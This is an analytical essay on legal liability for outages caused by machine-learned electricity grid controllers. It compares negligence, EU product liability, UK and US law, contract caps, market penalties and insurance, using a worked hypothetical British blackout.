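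The requirement of actual knowledge can discourage companies from testing their controllers thoroughly, because a company that finds a dangerous fault and goes ahead anyway has created evidence against itself. The Supreme Court of Texas limited this problem by noting that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. A plaintiff could use official warnings about AI in control systems to argue that the company knew the general danger and chose not to look for the particular one. That argument is plausible, but a general warning about neural networks is weaker evidence than an engineer's email about a specific fault.

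Two other parts of the Texas decision would make a learned controller harder to defend than the companies' conduct in 2021. The court was lenient about decisions people made in minutes during an emergency, whereas a company has months to decide whether to install software. The companies could also say that ERCOT had ordered them to shed load. ERCOT does not order anyone to use a neural network, so a company that chose one couldn't easily use that defence. If regulators adopted binding tests for learned controllers, a company that passed them would have a much better defence, even if the tests turned out to be too weak.

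The result could differ in other jurisdictions. The jury in *Food Pageant* applied a definition of gross negligence as failure to use even slight care, so a New York utility that had run a few serious tests might avoid liability for that reason alone. English law has no single definition of gross negligence, and its meaning usually depends on the contract.

German law could be the most demanding on this point, despite its caps. When an interruption causes a low-voltage customer purely financial loss, the law presumes that the network operator was at least grossly negligent unless the operator proves otherwise. An operator could probably do so if it had kept test results, version records and the controller's inputs, but would have much more trouble if it could not explain why its neural network had disconnected a town. Even then, its total liability for such losses would be capped at €8 million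 on the largest networks, unless it had acted intentionally.

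## When the vendor of a faulty controller is liable

The rules that limit claims against a utility don't generally protect the firm that sold it the controller. Someone harmed by an outage could sue that vendor in two main ways. In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the vendor owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and so caused the harm. In a product liability claim, they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the vendor can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution.

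The difference matters for learned controllers because a failure may leave little evidence of carelessness. Even if a vendor follows good practice in training and testing, its controller could still respond badly to a combination of voltage and price that nobody had tried.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The main European law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Member states must have national laws implementing the new directive in force by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, claimants there can't rely on the directive itself against a private vendor.

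Software is a product under the new Directive, whether it runs on a device or on the vendor's own servers. A neural network that sends commands to home batteries over the internet is therefore a product, as is one in a battery's firmware. The Directive does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, but a vendor that builds such software into a commercial controller is liable for its defects.

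Electricity is also a product, as it was under the 1985 rules. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local network operator liable after excess voltage damaged household appliances. The court treated the operator as the manufacturer because it had transformed the electricity to household voltage. In a blackout, the customer receives no electricity, so it is hard to argue that the electricity was defective. Unless a surge caused the damage, claimants would have to rely on a defect in the controller.

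The manufacturer may be the firm that developed the product or one that put its own name on it. A firm that makes a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a network operator that trained its own controller would be the manufacturer of that controller. A battery maker is liable for another firm's faulty software if the battery maker authorised it, but not merely because its batteries can accept outside commands.

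When the vendor is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the vendor's authorised representative. If a utility downloads software directly from a firm in California, there may be no importer or authorised representative to sue.

### Defects, learning and updates

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A battery controller that overheats a cable and starts a fire is probably defective in this sense, but one that only buys power at the wrong hours is just a poor product.

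A voltage controller that works well on ordinary days but amplifies a rare oscillation is harder to judge. The vendor could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a grid without blackouts, and the claimant could reply that people are at least entitled to expect a controller not to start one. The claimant's argument would be stronger for a protection relay, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

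Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning. According to the Directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. A vendor therefore can't escape liability by showing that the controller learned the dangerous response after the sale.

One successful claim could make later claims over the same fleet easier, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A fleet of 400,000 batteries running the same frozen model fits that description well. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so vendors have one less reason to delay a fix.

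Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, and a vendor has control if it can supply updates. A vendor that retrains its model every month is therefore responsible for each version. A vendor can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to maintain safety, even though the Directive creates no separate duty to supply one.

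Claimants generally have to sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm, and within ten years of the product reaching the market. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and continuous learning can count as one. A controller sold in 2025 could probably come under the new rules if retraining substantially modified it in 2027. Routine retraining that the vendor foresaw in its original risk assessment probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. If a network operator substantially modifies the controller without the vendor's consent and puts it back into service, the operator becomes liable as a manufacturer.

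### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and training records. It can also require the vendor to present this evidence in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. These rules don't cover third parties. The network operator may hold the recordings of what the controller did on the day of the failure, and a claimant who sues only the vendor will need to use national law to get them.

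The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but five presumptions make this easier. The vendor can try to rebut any of them.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The vendor withholds its simulation results |
| The product breached a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | A high-risk controller has no event log, although the AI Act requires one |
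| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | A home battery overcharges and catches fire on a normal day |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A faulty voltage controller and burnt-out appliances |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | A neural network that probably started a cascade |

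The last presumption would probably matter most. The Directive names machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Suppose experts think there is a 60% chance that a controller's fault started a blackout. Many continental courts normally require much greater certainty, so this presumption could decide the case. But the claimant would still need evidence that the fault was a likely cause, and the expert investigation of the Iberian blackout took almost eleven months.

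### Defences available to the vendor

The most relevant defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, so a vendor's own ignorance isn't enough. The vendor might argue that no feasible test would have found a fault triggered by one input combination in a billion, but engineers already know that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

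A German case suggests that this general knowledge could defeat the defence. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a reusable mineral water bottle that had exploded. The manufacturer couldn't use the defence because the industry knew that such bottles could have hairline cracks, even if no available test would have found the crack in that bottle. Courts might treat a neural network differently because its fault is in the design, but the reasoning could still be used against vendors. Member states can also exclude the defence for particular types of product.

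A vendor can avoid liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but passing a grid-code test doesn't meet this condition. A vendor would have a better argument if its controller kept reactive power at a fixed proportion of output because Spanish rules required it. The vendor of a component has a separate defence if the fault came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

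The vendor's liability to the injured person stays the same if the network operator also made mistakes, but the injured person's own carelessness can reduce it. The Directive prevents contracts and national laws from capping what the injured person can recover, so a cap like Germany's for network operators couldn't reduce a claim under the Directive.

### Three claimants after an outage

Only natural persons can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial loss or for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. These limits would apply even if a defective voltage controller caused a 16-hour blackout, as long as the one in Spain.

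A patient's home ventilator stops when its backup battery runs out after eight hours. Of the three claimants, the patient has the strongest case, because the Directive covers injury and death and doesn't require a contract with the vendor. The tenant in *Strauss* lost because he lacked a contractual relationship with the utility. The ventilator's small battery wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability if a defect in the controller was also a cause. The patient could also sue the ventilator's manufacturer, since the public is entitled to expect especially high safety from life-sustaining devices.

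If a surge destroys a household's €700 freezer and the food inside when the power returns, the household can claim for both. The new rules have no minimum amount, unlike the 1985 directive. A laptop used for both work and leisure would also be covered, but the work files on it would not. If the faulty controller was in the household's own battery, the household couldn't claim for the battery itself. Few people would sue over a freezer, but an insurer that pays can take over the claim. If insurers paid 100,000 households €400 each, they could seek €40 million from the vendor.

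A factory that loses €2 million of production in an outage can claim nothing under the Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A ruined furnace would also be excluded, as professional property, and so would a self-employed baker's spoiled batch of dough. Companies bear much of the economic cost of a large outage, so these limits exclude much of that cost.

### What fault-based law leaves to the claimant

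In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that could have helped the factory. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any kind of loss that national law recognised. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

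The factory must therefore rely on national law, and will usually have to prove fault, damage and causation without those aids. French law allows claims for purely financial loss, but the factory would have to show what the vendor did wrong and how that caused the power cut. A breach of the AI Act might help to prove that the vendor was at fault.

German law is stricter about which types of loss a claimant can recover. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a factory's claim for lost production after a digger damaged a power cable. Six years later it allowed a poultry farm to claim for eggs that spoiled when a power cut stopped the incubator, because the eggs were damaged property. German courts also require a manufacturer to disprove fault once a claimant has shown that a defective product damaged their property. A German factory might therefore have a workable claim against the vendor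 for a ruined furnace, but not for lost production.

### Great Britain

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the 1985 European directive, imposes strict liability for defective goods and electricity but doesn't mention software. English judges have doubted for decades whether software counts as goods. In a 1996 case, one suggested that a disk carrying a faulty program was goods but the program itself was not.

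The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Its 2026 legal statement concluded that strict liability typically applies only to AI within a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The law firm Burges Salmon agrees in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that pure software is unlikely to count as goods. The UKJT's statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones.

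The same neural network could therefore be subject to strict liability in a battery's firmware but not on an aggregator's server, where it could do far more damage. Even for firmware, the liability may fall on the battery's manufacturer rather than the separate firm that trained the model. The Act is also hard to apply to a faulty update, because a producer has a defence if the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product. For electricity, what matters is whether the defect existed at generation, before transmission, so the Act probably wouldn't cover a surge that a network controller caused later.

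The law firm Freshfields quotes the UKJT's view that "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if strict liability doesn't apply and nobody was at fault. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without being negligent itself, but SCL explains that nobody is liable in this way for an AI system, because it has no legal personality.

The ventilator patient would therefore usually have to prove that the cloud vendor was careless. If several failures had each been enough to cause the blackout, the patient couldn't show that the blackout would have been avoided but for the controller. English courts have alternative tests for such cases, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reports that the UKJT saw no reason why these tests couldn't apply to AI. The household would also have to prove negligence, and even if the Act applied, it would exclude property claims of £275 or less. Under *Spartan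 Steel*, the factory couldn't recover damages for most of its lost production.

Reform is under way but slow. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose". The Commission's consultation, *Product liability*, opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, with a final report expected in late 2027. It provisionally proposes to cover software and AI however the vendor delivers them, and to compensate for damage to property used both privately and professionally. Courts could presume a defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties.

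Whether Britain would follow the EU was a key question before the consultation opened, according to Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU*. The provisional proposals are close to the EU rules, but Parliament would have to legislate, so a change before 2028 seems unlikely. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, expects a separate government consultation in 2027, but it would matter only if an attacker exploited an insecure controller.

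### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), which reproduces an abstract by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, describes an online gambling application that was a product in one state but not in another. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Grid software raises fewer speech issues. A controller sold in identical copies to fifty aggregators looks more like a product than one a vendor trains for a single utility.

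Duffourc also points out that courts traditionally look for a defect in a product's fixed condition, which is difficult with AI because it shows something more like behaviour. The usual tests for a defective design can still work. Some states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but this helps little with equipment that consumers never see. Many ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

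Suppose a fallback controller would cost $200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a $500 million loss by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, so a jury could reasonably find the design without it defective. The claimant would only have to show that a cheap safeguard would have contained the failure, not explain why the neural network failed. Although this test is labeled strict liability, it is close to negligence because it compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit.

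The economic loss rule blocks most of the factory's claim. In *East River Steamship* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that companies chartering supertankers couldn't sue the manufacturer of the ships' defective turbines in tort, because the turbines had damaged only themselves. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost income during a months-long leak from a gas storage site, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A factory that stopped working but wasn't damaged would probably lose for the same reason.

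Congress is considering one bill that would expand AI developers' liability and another that would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developers in federal court. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals use their AI, provided the developers disclose certain information about it. Neither appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability, but it focuses on the misuse of advanced models, not faulty grid controllers.

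### Whether vendors should be strictly liable

Strict liability has two main advantages here. The claimant doesn't have to reconstruct how the vendor trained its model, and the vendor has to pay for harm that remains even after reasonable precautions. Suppose a vendor earns £10 million a year from a controller and spends £3 million of it on reasonable testing, but the controller still causes an average of £8 million of harm a year. Under a negligence rule, the vendor keeps £7 million and other people bear the £8 million. Under strict liability, the vendor would lose £1 million a year, so it would have to improve the controller or stop selling it.

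*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful AI developers can too freely pass liability to the firms that use their systems, even though those firms are often less able to identify the risks. This objection applies more to a small aggregator that buys from a large software company than to a national grid operator that buys from a start-up.

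In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications. One reason is that a developer may receive only part of the benefit its system creates. If the controller above also cut customers' bills by £6 million a year, society would gain a net £5 million, but strict liability would still make the controller unprofitable. Freshfields notes that the Law Commission's terms of reference for the British review also make promoting innovation a consideration.

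Vendors of grid software can partly avoid this problem because they sell to firms that can pay more for a controller that saves money. Developers of general-purpose models, the subject of Ramakrishnan's article, have more trouble charging for benefits spread across millions of users. Ramakrishnan also values negligence because it is flexible enough to handle models that can do many jobs, but that flexibility matters less for a controller with one job.

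Negligence can work better than strict liability when the vendor couldn't pay for the worst outcome. Suppose a vendor with £50 million in assets could spend £400,000 a year to halve the annual chance of a £4 billion blackout, from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would save the public an average of £20 million a year. Under strict liability, it would reduce the vendor's expected payments by only £250,000 a year, because the vendor can't pay more than it owns. Under negligence, a vendor that took the precaution would owe nothing, so it would save an average of £500,000 a year, more than the precaution costs. This works only if courts can tell careful vendors from careless ones.

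Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer with more money at stake could demand the precaution. But Weil and colleagues acknowledge that if AI controlling critical infrastructure failed, the losses could be so large that they might be uninsurable. They also propose larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks, so that a vendor would pay more after a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe.

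Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that would make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly performed less safely than people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic losses, but only where the model's behaviour closely resembled serious human wrongdoing. A voltage oscillation would hardly qualify, so the factory's claim would still fail.

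Strict liability for injuries and damage to household property seems the better rule when a controller is sold in many identical copies. The victims can't inspect the software or negotiate with its vendor, and the vendor can include the expected cost of compensation in its price. The case for making the vendor pay for a factory's lost production is weaker, because the factory can insure against the loss or install backup power.

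Neither strict liability nor the EU's disclosure rules give vendors enough reason to look for problems. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Strict liability reduces part of this problem, because a vendor can't avoid liability by not knowing about a defect, but test results can still help a claimant prove one. The disclosure rules don't fully solve it either, since a vendor has no results to hand over from a test it chose not to run. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

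## How the loss is divided between vendor, aggregator and operator

A vendor that is liable to the victims of an outage may be able to pass the cost on through its contract with the aggregator. A contract can also leave an aggregator with most of the cost of a vendor's mistake. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects firms to divide liability for AI mainly by contract, with negligence applying where no contract does. Contracts in the electricity industry usually cap liability far below the cost of a blackout.

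### Caps in software contracts

Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months and exclude lost profit. If an aggregator paid £1 a year for each of 400,000 batteries, the vendor would owe it at most £400,000. The vendor may also ask for an indemnity, a promise that the aggregator will reimburse it for claims by third parties. A contract with both the cap and the indemnity leaves nearly all the risk with the aggregator.

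The cap doesn't bind anyone outside the contract. A bakery with a valid claim for ruined bread could recover its full loss from the aggregator, which might get back only part of that from the vendor. A&O Shearman calls firms the "squeezed middle" when they are liable to their customers but can't pass that liability on to their suppliers.

An aggregator with enough bargaining power could ask for a warranty, such as a promise that no update will make the fleet change its output by more than 20 MW a minute. If it got one, it would only need to prove that the fleet had exceeded the limit, although the liability cap might still apply. Without a warranty, it would generally have to prove fault, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains.

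English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a vendor's standard terms. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council claimed about £1.3 million over a faulty program, and the supplier relied on a £100,000 cap. The courts rejected the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because two experienced businesses had negotiated the deal. A small aggregator on a large vendor's standard terms is closer to the council's position, while a national network operator would find it harder to escape a cap it had negotiated.

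The most relevant recent dispute is between Delta Air Lines and the security firm CrowdStrike. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta put its losses at $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta's claim of gross negligence proceed. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had not tested the update properly before releasing it everywhere, and a grid vendor could easily face the same allegation.

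In Britain's smart-meter network, Smart Energy Code Company's *SEC Section M* caps liability for some breaches at £1 million per incident or the amount recoverable from the responsible service provider, whichever is greater. Similar wording would help parties further down the chain from the vendor of a learned controller, because a contract that allowed more to be recovered from the vendor would automatically raise the cap on their own claims.

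### Flexibility agreements and connection terms

An aggregator that sells a service to NESO signs a separate agreement. NESO's *Flexibility Services Standard Agreement General Terms and Conditions*, a draft with no start date yet, generally makes each side liable to the other only for property damage, and excludes lost revenue and indirect loss. NESO's *Balancing Services Glossary of General Terms and Rules of Interpretation* limits liability to £500,000 per incident for equipment on the transmission system. The draft glossary gives no figure for home batteries and other equipment on local networks, but an earlier NESO version also used £500,000. There is also an overall cap of £2 million. None of these limits applies to death or injury caused by negligence.

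NESO would therefore recover very little after a fleet failure, because its main cost would be buying emergency reserve, which isn't property damage. It might have no claim at all if the batteries were trading in the wholesale market at the time, since the agreement covers only the services NESO buys.

The draft makes the aggregator fully responsible for its subcontractors' mistakes. A vendor that hosts the model and sends the commands is probably a subcontractor, but one that only licenses its software may not be. In that case, the aggregator could argue that a bad update was force majeure, an event beyond its reasonable control. The argument would fail if the aggregator's own lack of care was to blame, for instance if it installed the update on every battery without a trial.

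In a similar dispute, providers objected to the liability clauses in the network operators' standard flexibility agreement during a 2024 consultation. In *Standard Agreement for Flexibility Services v3 consultation feedback and response* (2024), the Energy Networks Association defended making a defaulting provider pay for replacement capacity up to a cap.

Customers who lose power have a contract with their local network operator, even though few have ever read it. Energy Networks Association's *National Terms of Connection*, in a version that took effect in January 2026, sets out the terms:

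| | Homes and small businesses | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Recoverable if the network operator was negligent or broke the agreement | Recoverable if a breach of the agreement directly caused it |
| Lost sales or production | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cap | £100,000 a year for businesses; no figure for homes | £1 million per incident |
| Claims in negligence | Allowed, within these limits | Waived, except for death and injury |

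The terms also advise homes and small businesses to consider insuring against the losses that the terms exclude. Large sites must keep their equipment from interfering with the network. If a site impairs voltage regulation, its owner must pay the network operator's resulting costs in full. The £1 million cap might not apply to these costs, because the clause may count as an indemnity. A supermarket that let an aggregator run its batteries could therefore have to pay for the aggregator's mistake.

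The new load control licence would put new duties on aggregators, but it could also give them some protection. It will require them to join the agreement behind the Grid Code, whose text, NESO's *CUSC* (2024), has its own clause limiting liability. That clause would probably limit what other members could claim from them.

### Market charges and the Elliott penalties

Electricity markets make firms pay for failing to deliver, whether or not they were careless. In Britain, the settlement system compares what each supplier or trader bought for a half hour with what its customers used. A firm that is short pays the imbalance price for the difference. If 400,000 batteries due to discharge at 3 kW each charged at 3 kW instead, the shortfall would be 2.4 GW, or 400 MWh over ten minutes. The rules have valued forced disconnections at £6,000 per MWh when calculating the imbalance price, so the payment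 could reach £2.4 million if that value set the price. None of this money would go to people who had lost power. The households' electricity supplier would normally make the payment, then try to recover it from the aggregator.

Other British charges are smaller. A firm that fails to deliver frequency response mainly loses its payment for the period. For 100 MW at an illustrative price of £5 per MW per hour, four hours' payment is £2,000. NESO proposed a tiered performance regime and the suspension of units, but in July 2026 it reported that Ofgem had asked it to consult again. Capacity market penalties wouldn't apply to a sudden failure, because they require at least four hours' notice.

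PJM's charges are much larger. It pays power plants for capacity, a commitment to be available in emergencies. If a plant delivers less than PJM expects during an emergency, PJM charges it for the shortfall and gives the money to plants that delivered more. A plant that produced 150 MW when PJM expected 400 MW would be 250 MW short and, at an illustrative $3,000 per MWh, would owe $750,000 an hour.

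During Winter Storm Elliott, on 23 and 24 December 2022, 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly offline at the peak, and gas plants accounted for about 70% of it, Utility Dive reported. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023) puts the initial penalties at about $1.8 billion. The rules excused a plant only if it was on an outage that PJM had approved, or if PJM had not scheduled it or had told it to produce less, so a faulty controller would not have been an excuse.

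The owners filed fifteen complaints, some alleging errors in PJM's demand forecast. The settlement cut the penalties by 31.7% and released nearly all claims against PJM, so FERC never had to decide whether a bad forecast should reduce a generator's penalty. That question will matter more as operators adopt learned forecasts. PJM's *Informational update performance assessment interval settlements* (2024) gives the final penalty total as about $1.25 billion before interest, with 71% spread over nine months.

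Elliott is good evidence that market rules can work faster than courts. FERC approved the settlement within a year of the storm, while the Texas storm cases still haven't gone to trial after more than five years. But large automatic charges can bankrupt the firms that owe them. PIOGA, a trade body for Pennsylvania's oil and gas industry, mentions a generator that filed for bankruptcy after more than $30 million in penalties. According to Utility Dive, the settlement didn't cover bankruptcy cases that had already begun, including Lincoln Power's. A plant owner would struggle to recover such a penalty from its software vendor, because the typical contract excludes financial loss.

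Britain could adopt a smaller version for fleets, with a fixed charge for each megawatt that moves faster than an agreed ramp rate. NESO could measure this without examining the neural network. The charge would have to be high enough to justify the cost of careful testing but low enough that one bad day wouldn't bankrupt an aggregator.

### What insurance would pay for

Liability insurance covers only what the insured firm legally owes. If English law doesn't let shops claim for lost sales, the vendor's insurer owes them nothing. Policies also commonly treat all claims from one cause as a single claim, so thousands of victims of one faulty update might have to share a £5 million limit.

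Cyber insurance may not cover losses from a bad update. Many policies exclude the failure of electricity, telecoms or other infrastructure outside the policyholder's control, which would defeat a shop's claim after a blackout. An aggregator could argue that its own software was within its control, but some wordings exclude every loss from an infrastructure failure, whatever caused the failure. Cyber policies also often exclude property damage, the one kind of loss that blackout victims have a reasonable chance of recovering from the aggregator.

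The shop might instead claim on its business interruption policy. These policies can cover a failure of the public electricity supply, but they often exclude deliberate restrictions by the supplier. Load shedding is deliberate, even though a relay carries it out, so the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies. Some British insurers have also added exclusions for a failure of the national grid. The Energy Networks Association's advice to consider insurance is reasonable for a local fault, but a small business may find it hard to follow for a national one.

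Since 2025, insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. A battery controller that produces only power commands probably isn't generative AI, although the vendor may have used generative AI to write the controller's code. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, whose definition of AI would include almost any learned controller. An aggregator that replaced a conventional controller with a learned one could lose its insurance cover without noticing.

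Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Grid software is difficult for these insurers because one fault can produce many claims at once. Weil and colleagues warn that many applications may fail together if they depend on the same model. An insurer covering fifty aggregators that use the same vendor could face claims from all of them after a single fault.

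### An illustrative British outage

In a hypothetical case, a vendor hosts a learned controller for an aggregator with 400,000 home batteries. One evening the vendor releases an update, and a few minutes later every battery switches from discharging at 3 kW to charging at 3 kW. The 2.4 GW swing exceeds the 1.8 GW loss that NESO must plan for, and frequency falls to 48.8 Hz. Local network operators carry out the automatic load shedding that NESO relies on, which disconnects 900 MW of demand for one hour.

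NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives £23,575 per MWh, in 2025 prices, as the most commonly used value of lost supply. It comes from an older study, and the £17,000 used earlier for the 2019 outage is roughly the same estimate before inflation. The cost is therefore:

900 MWh × £23,575 = £21.2 million

NERA's own updated value, £23,271, gives £20.9 million. If the outage affected 1.1 million customers, as in 2019, the average customer would lose about £19, which is too little for most people to sue over.

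This is an estimate of what customers would accept as compensation for the interruption, so it includes inconvenience for which no court would award damages. NERA found that the value varies with the season, the type of customer and the length of the outage. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) adds other costs for long outages, but those matter less when the outage lasts only an hour. To follow the claims, suppose the £21.2 million consists of £9 million in household inconvenience, £11 million in lost business and £1.2 million in property damage, mostly ruined materials in factories.

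| Claim | Legal basis | Main obstacle | Cap | Recourse after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against the local network operator | Connection terms or negligence | It disconnected them as the industry's rules required | £100,000 a year for a small business; £1 million per incident for a large site | Aggregator or vendor, if also liable for the same damage |
| Customers against NESO | Negligence | It has no contract with them and had met the security standard | None by contract | Flexibility agreement, for property damage only |
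| Customers against the aggregator | Negligence | They must prove a duty of care and carelessness, and can't claim for lost trade | None | Vendor, up to the contract's cap |
| Customers against the vendor | Negligence | The same, and the vendor holds most of the evidence | None | Aggregator, for its share of the blame |
| NESO against the aggregator | Flexibility agreement | Its reserve costs aren't property damage | Probably £500,000 per incident | Vendor, under the software contract |
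| Aggregator against the vendor | Software contract | The contract excludes lost profit | £400,000 | Possibly another supplier, such as a data provider |

The customers' best claims are against the aggregator and the vendor for the £1.2 million of property damage. *Spartan Steel* supports these claims, since the factory in that case recovered the value of the metal damaged by the power cut. The load-shedding relays probably don't break the chain of causation, because they did what anyone in the industry would expect. A court might still hesitate to impose a duty of care towards a million strangers. On the vendor's duty, A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has actively sent out updates to deal with risks.

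If both firms are liable, the final division depends partly on which one the customers sue. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets a firm that has paid recover a fair share from another firm liable for the same damage. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* describes the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that pays for harm from a faulty diagnostic tool and then seeks a contribution from the developer. Suppose a court considers the vendor 75% responsible, which is £900,000 of the £1.2 million, and the contract's cap also covers contribution claims:

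| Who the customers sue | Vendor finally pays | Aggregator finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator | £400,000, because of the cap | £800,000 |
| The vendor | £900,000 | £300,000 |
| The vendor, with an indemnity from the aggregator | Nothing, if the aggregator can pay | £1.2 million |

Compensation is at most £1.2 million, so the people and businesses that lost power bear at least £20 million, or 94%, of the loss. If no one can prove carelessness, they bear all of it. The imbalance charge in this case could be twice the total compensation, but it would go to other firms in the market.

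### How the result changes with the facts

Customers would probably still have no claim against NESO if it had approved the controller beforehand, because a public body doesn't normally owe the whole public a duty of care when it checks someone else's equipment. Under the Energy Networks Association's terms for large sites, inspecting equipment, or not rejecting it, also gives no assurance that it is safe. The approval could help the aggregator show that it had taken reasonable care. If that defence succeeded, and the vendor had also been careful, customers would recover nothing, so approval might reduce compensation. The approval would help the aggregator much less if NESO had tested one battery and the aggregator then ran 400,000.

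Most of the responsibility would move to the aggregator if it had retrained the controller. The vendor could show that its own version behaved properly and that the aggregator's data caused the dangerous response. The aggregator would probably pay the full £1.2 million, with no recourse. The vendor could still share the blame if it had supplied a faulty retraining tool or had advised the aggregator to skip the fleet test.

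A warning from the vendor would matter more if it was specific. If the manual forbade installing an update on more than 5,000 batteries before a 24-hour trial, and the aggregator ignored it, the vendor would have a strong defence. A general statement that AI can make mistakes would help the vendor very little. The UKJT accepts that ignoring a warning can reduce a user's own damages, but the bakery never saw the manual, so the aggregator's carelessness wouldn't reduce the bakery's claim. In this case, the vendor itself sent the update to every battery, so it would struggle to rely on its own warning.

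The division of the loss is least certain when two vendors' controllers interact. Suppose vendor A's controller switches 200,000 batteries to charging when the price drops. Vendor B's controller treats the jump in demand as the start of the evening peak and charges another 200,000 before prices rise. Each fleet causes a swing of 1.2 GW, which the grid could withstand alone, but together they cause an outage. The outage would not have happened without both controllers, so causation is fairly easy to prove for each vendor. Fault is harder to prove, because both controllers passed reasonable tests and neither vendor could see the other's model.

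Causation also becomes difficult to prove when more fleets are involved. Suppose five aggregators have 80,000 batteries each, and any swing above 1.8 GW causes load shedding. Each fleet adds 480 MW, for a total of 2.4 GW. Removing any one fleet would still leave a swing of 1.92 GW, so each aggregator can truthfully say that the outage would have happened without it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can then ask whether each firm materially contributed to the damage. But the test applies only to firms that each breached a duty of care, so if all five were careful, whoever suffered the loss would have to bear it.

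A claimant's best argument is probably that careful firms would have added random delays or ramp limits, because the government had already warned about synchronised switching. A numerical ramp limit in the Grid Code would make this argument much stronger.

### The same outage under EU and US law

In the EU, if households suffered £200,000 of the property damage and the new product liability rules covered the controller, they could claim that sum from the vendor without proving carelessness. Businesses would still have to rely on national law. The biggest change would be in France, where businesses could also claim for the £11 million of lost business if they could prove fault and causation.

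The Product Liability Directive also allows a battery maker to agree to waive its right to recover compensation from a firm whose software it builds into its product, if that firm is small or very small. This protects start-ups, but a battery maker that agreed to it would have to check the controller more carefully.

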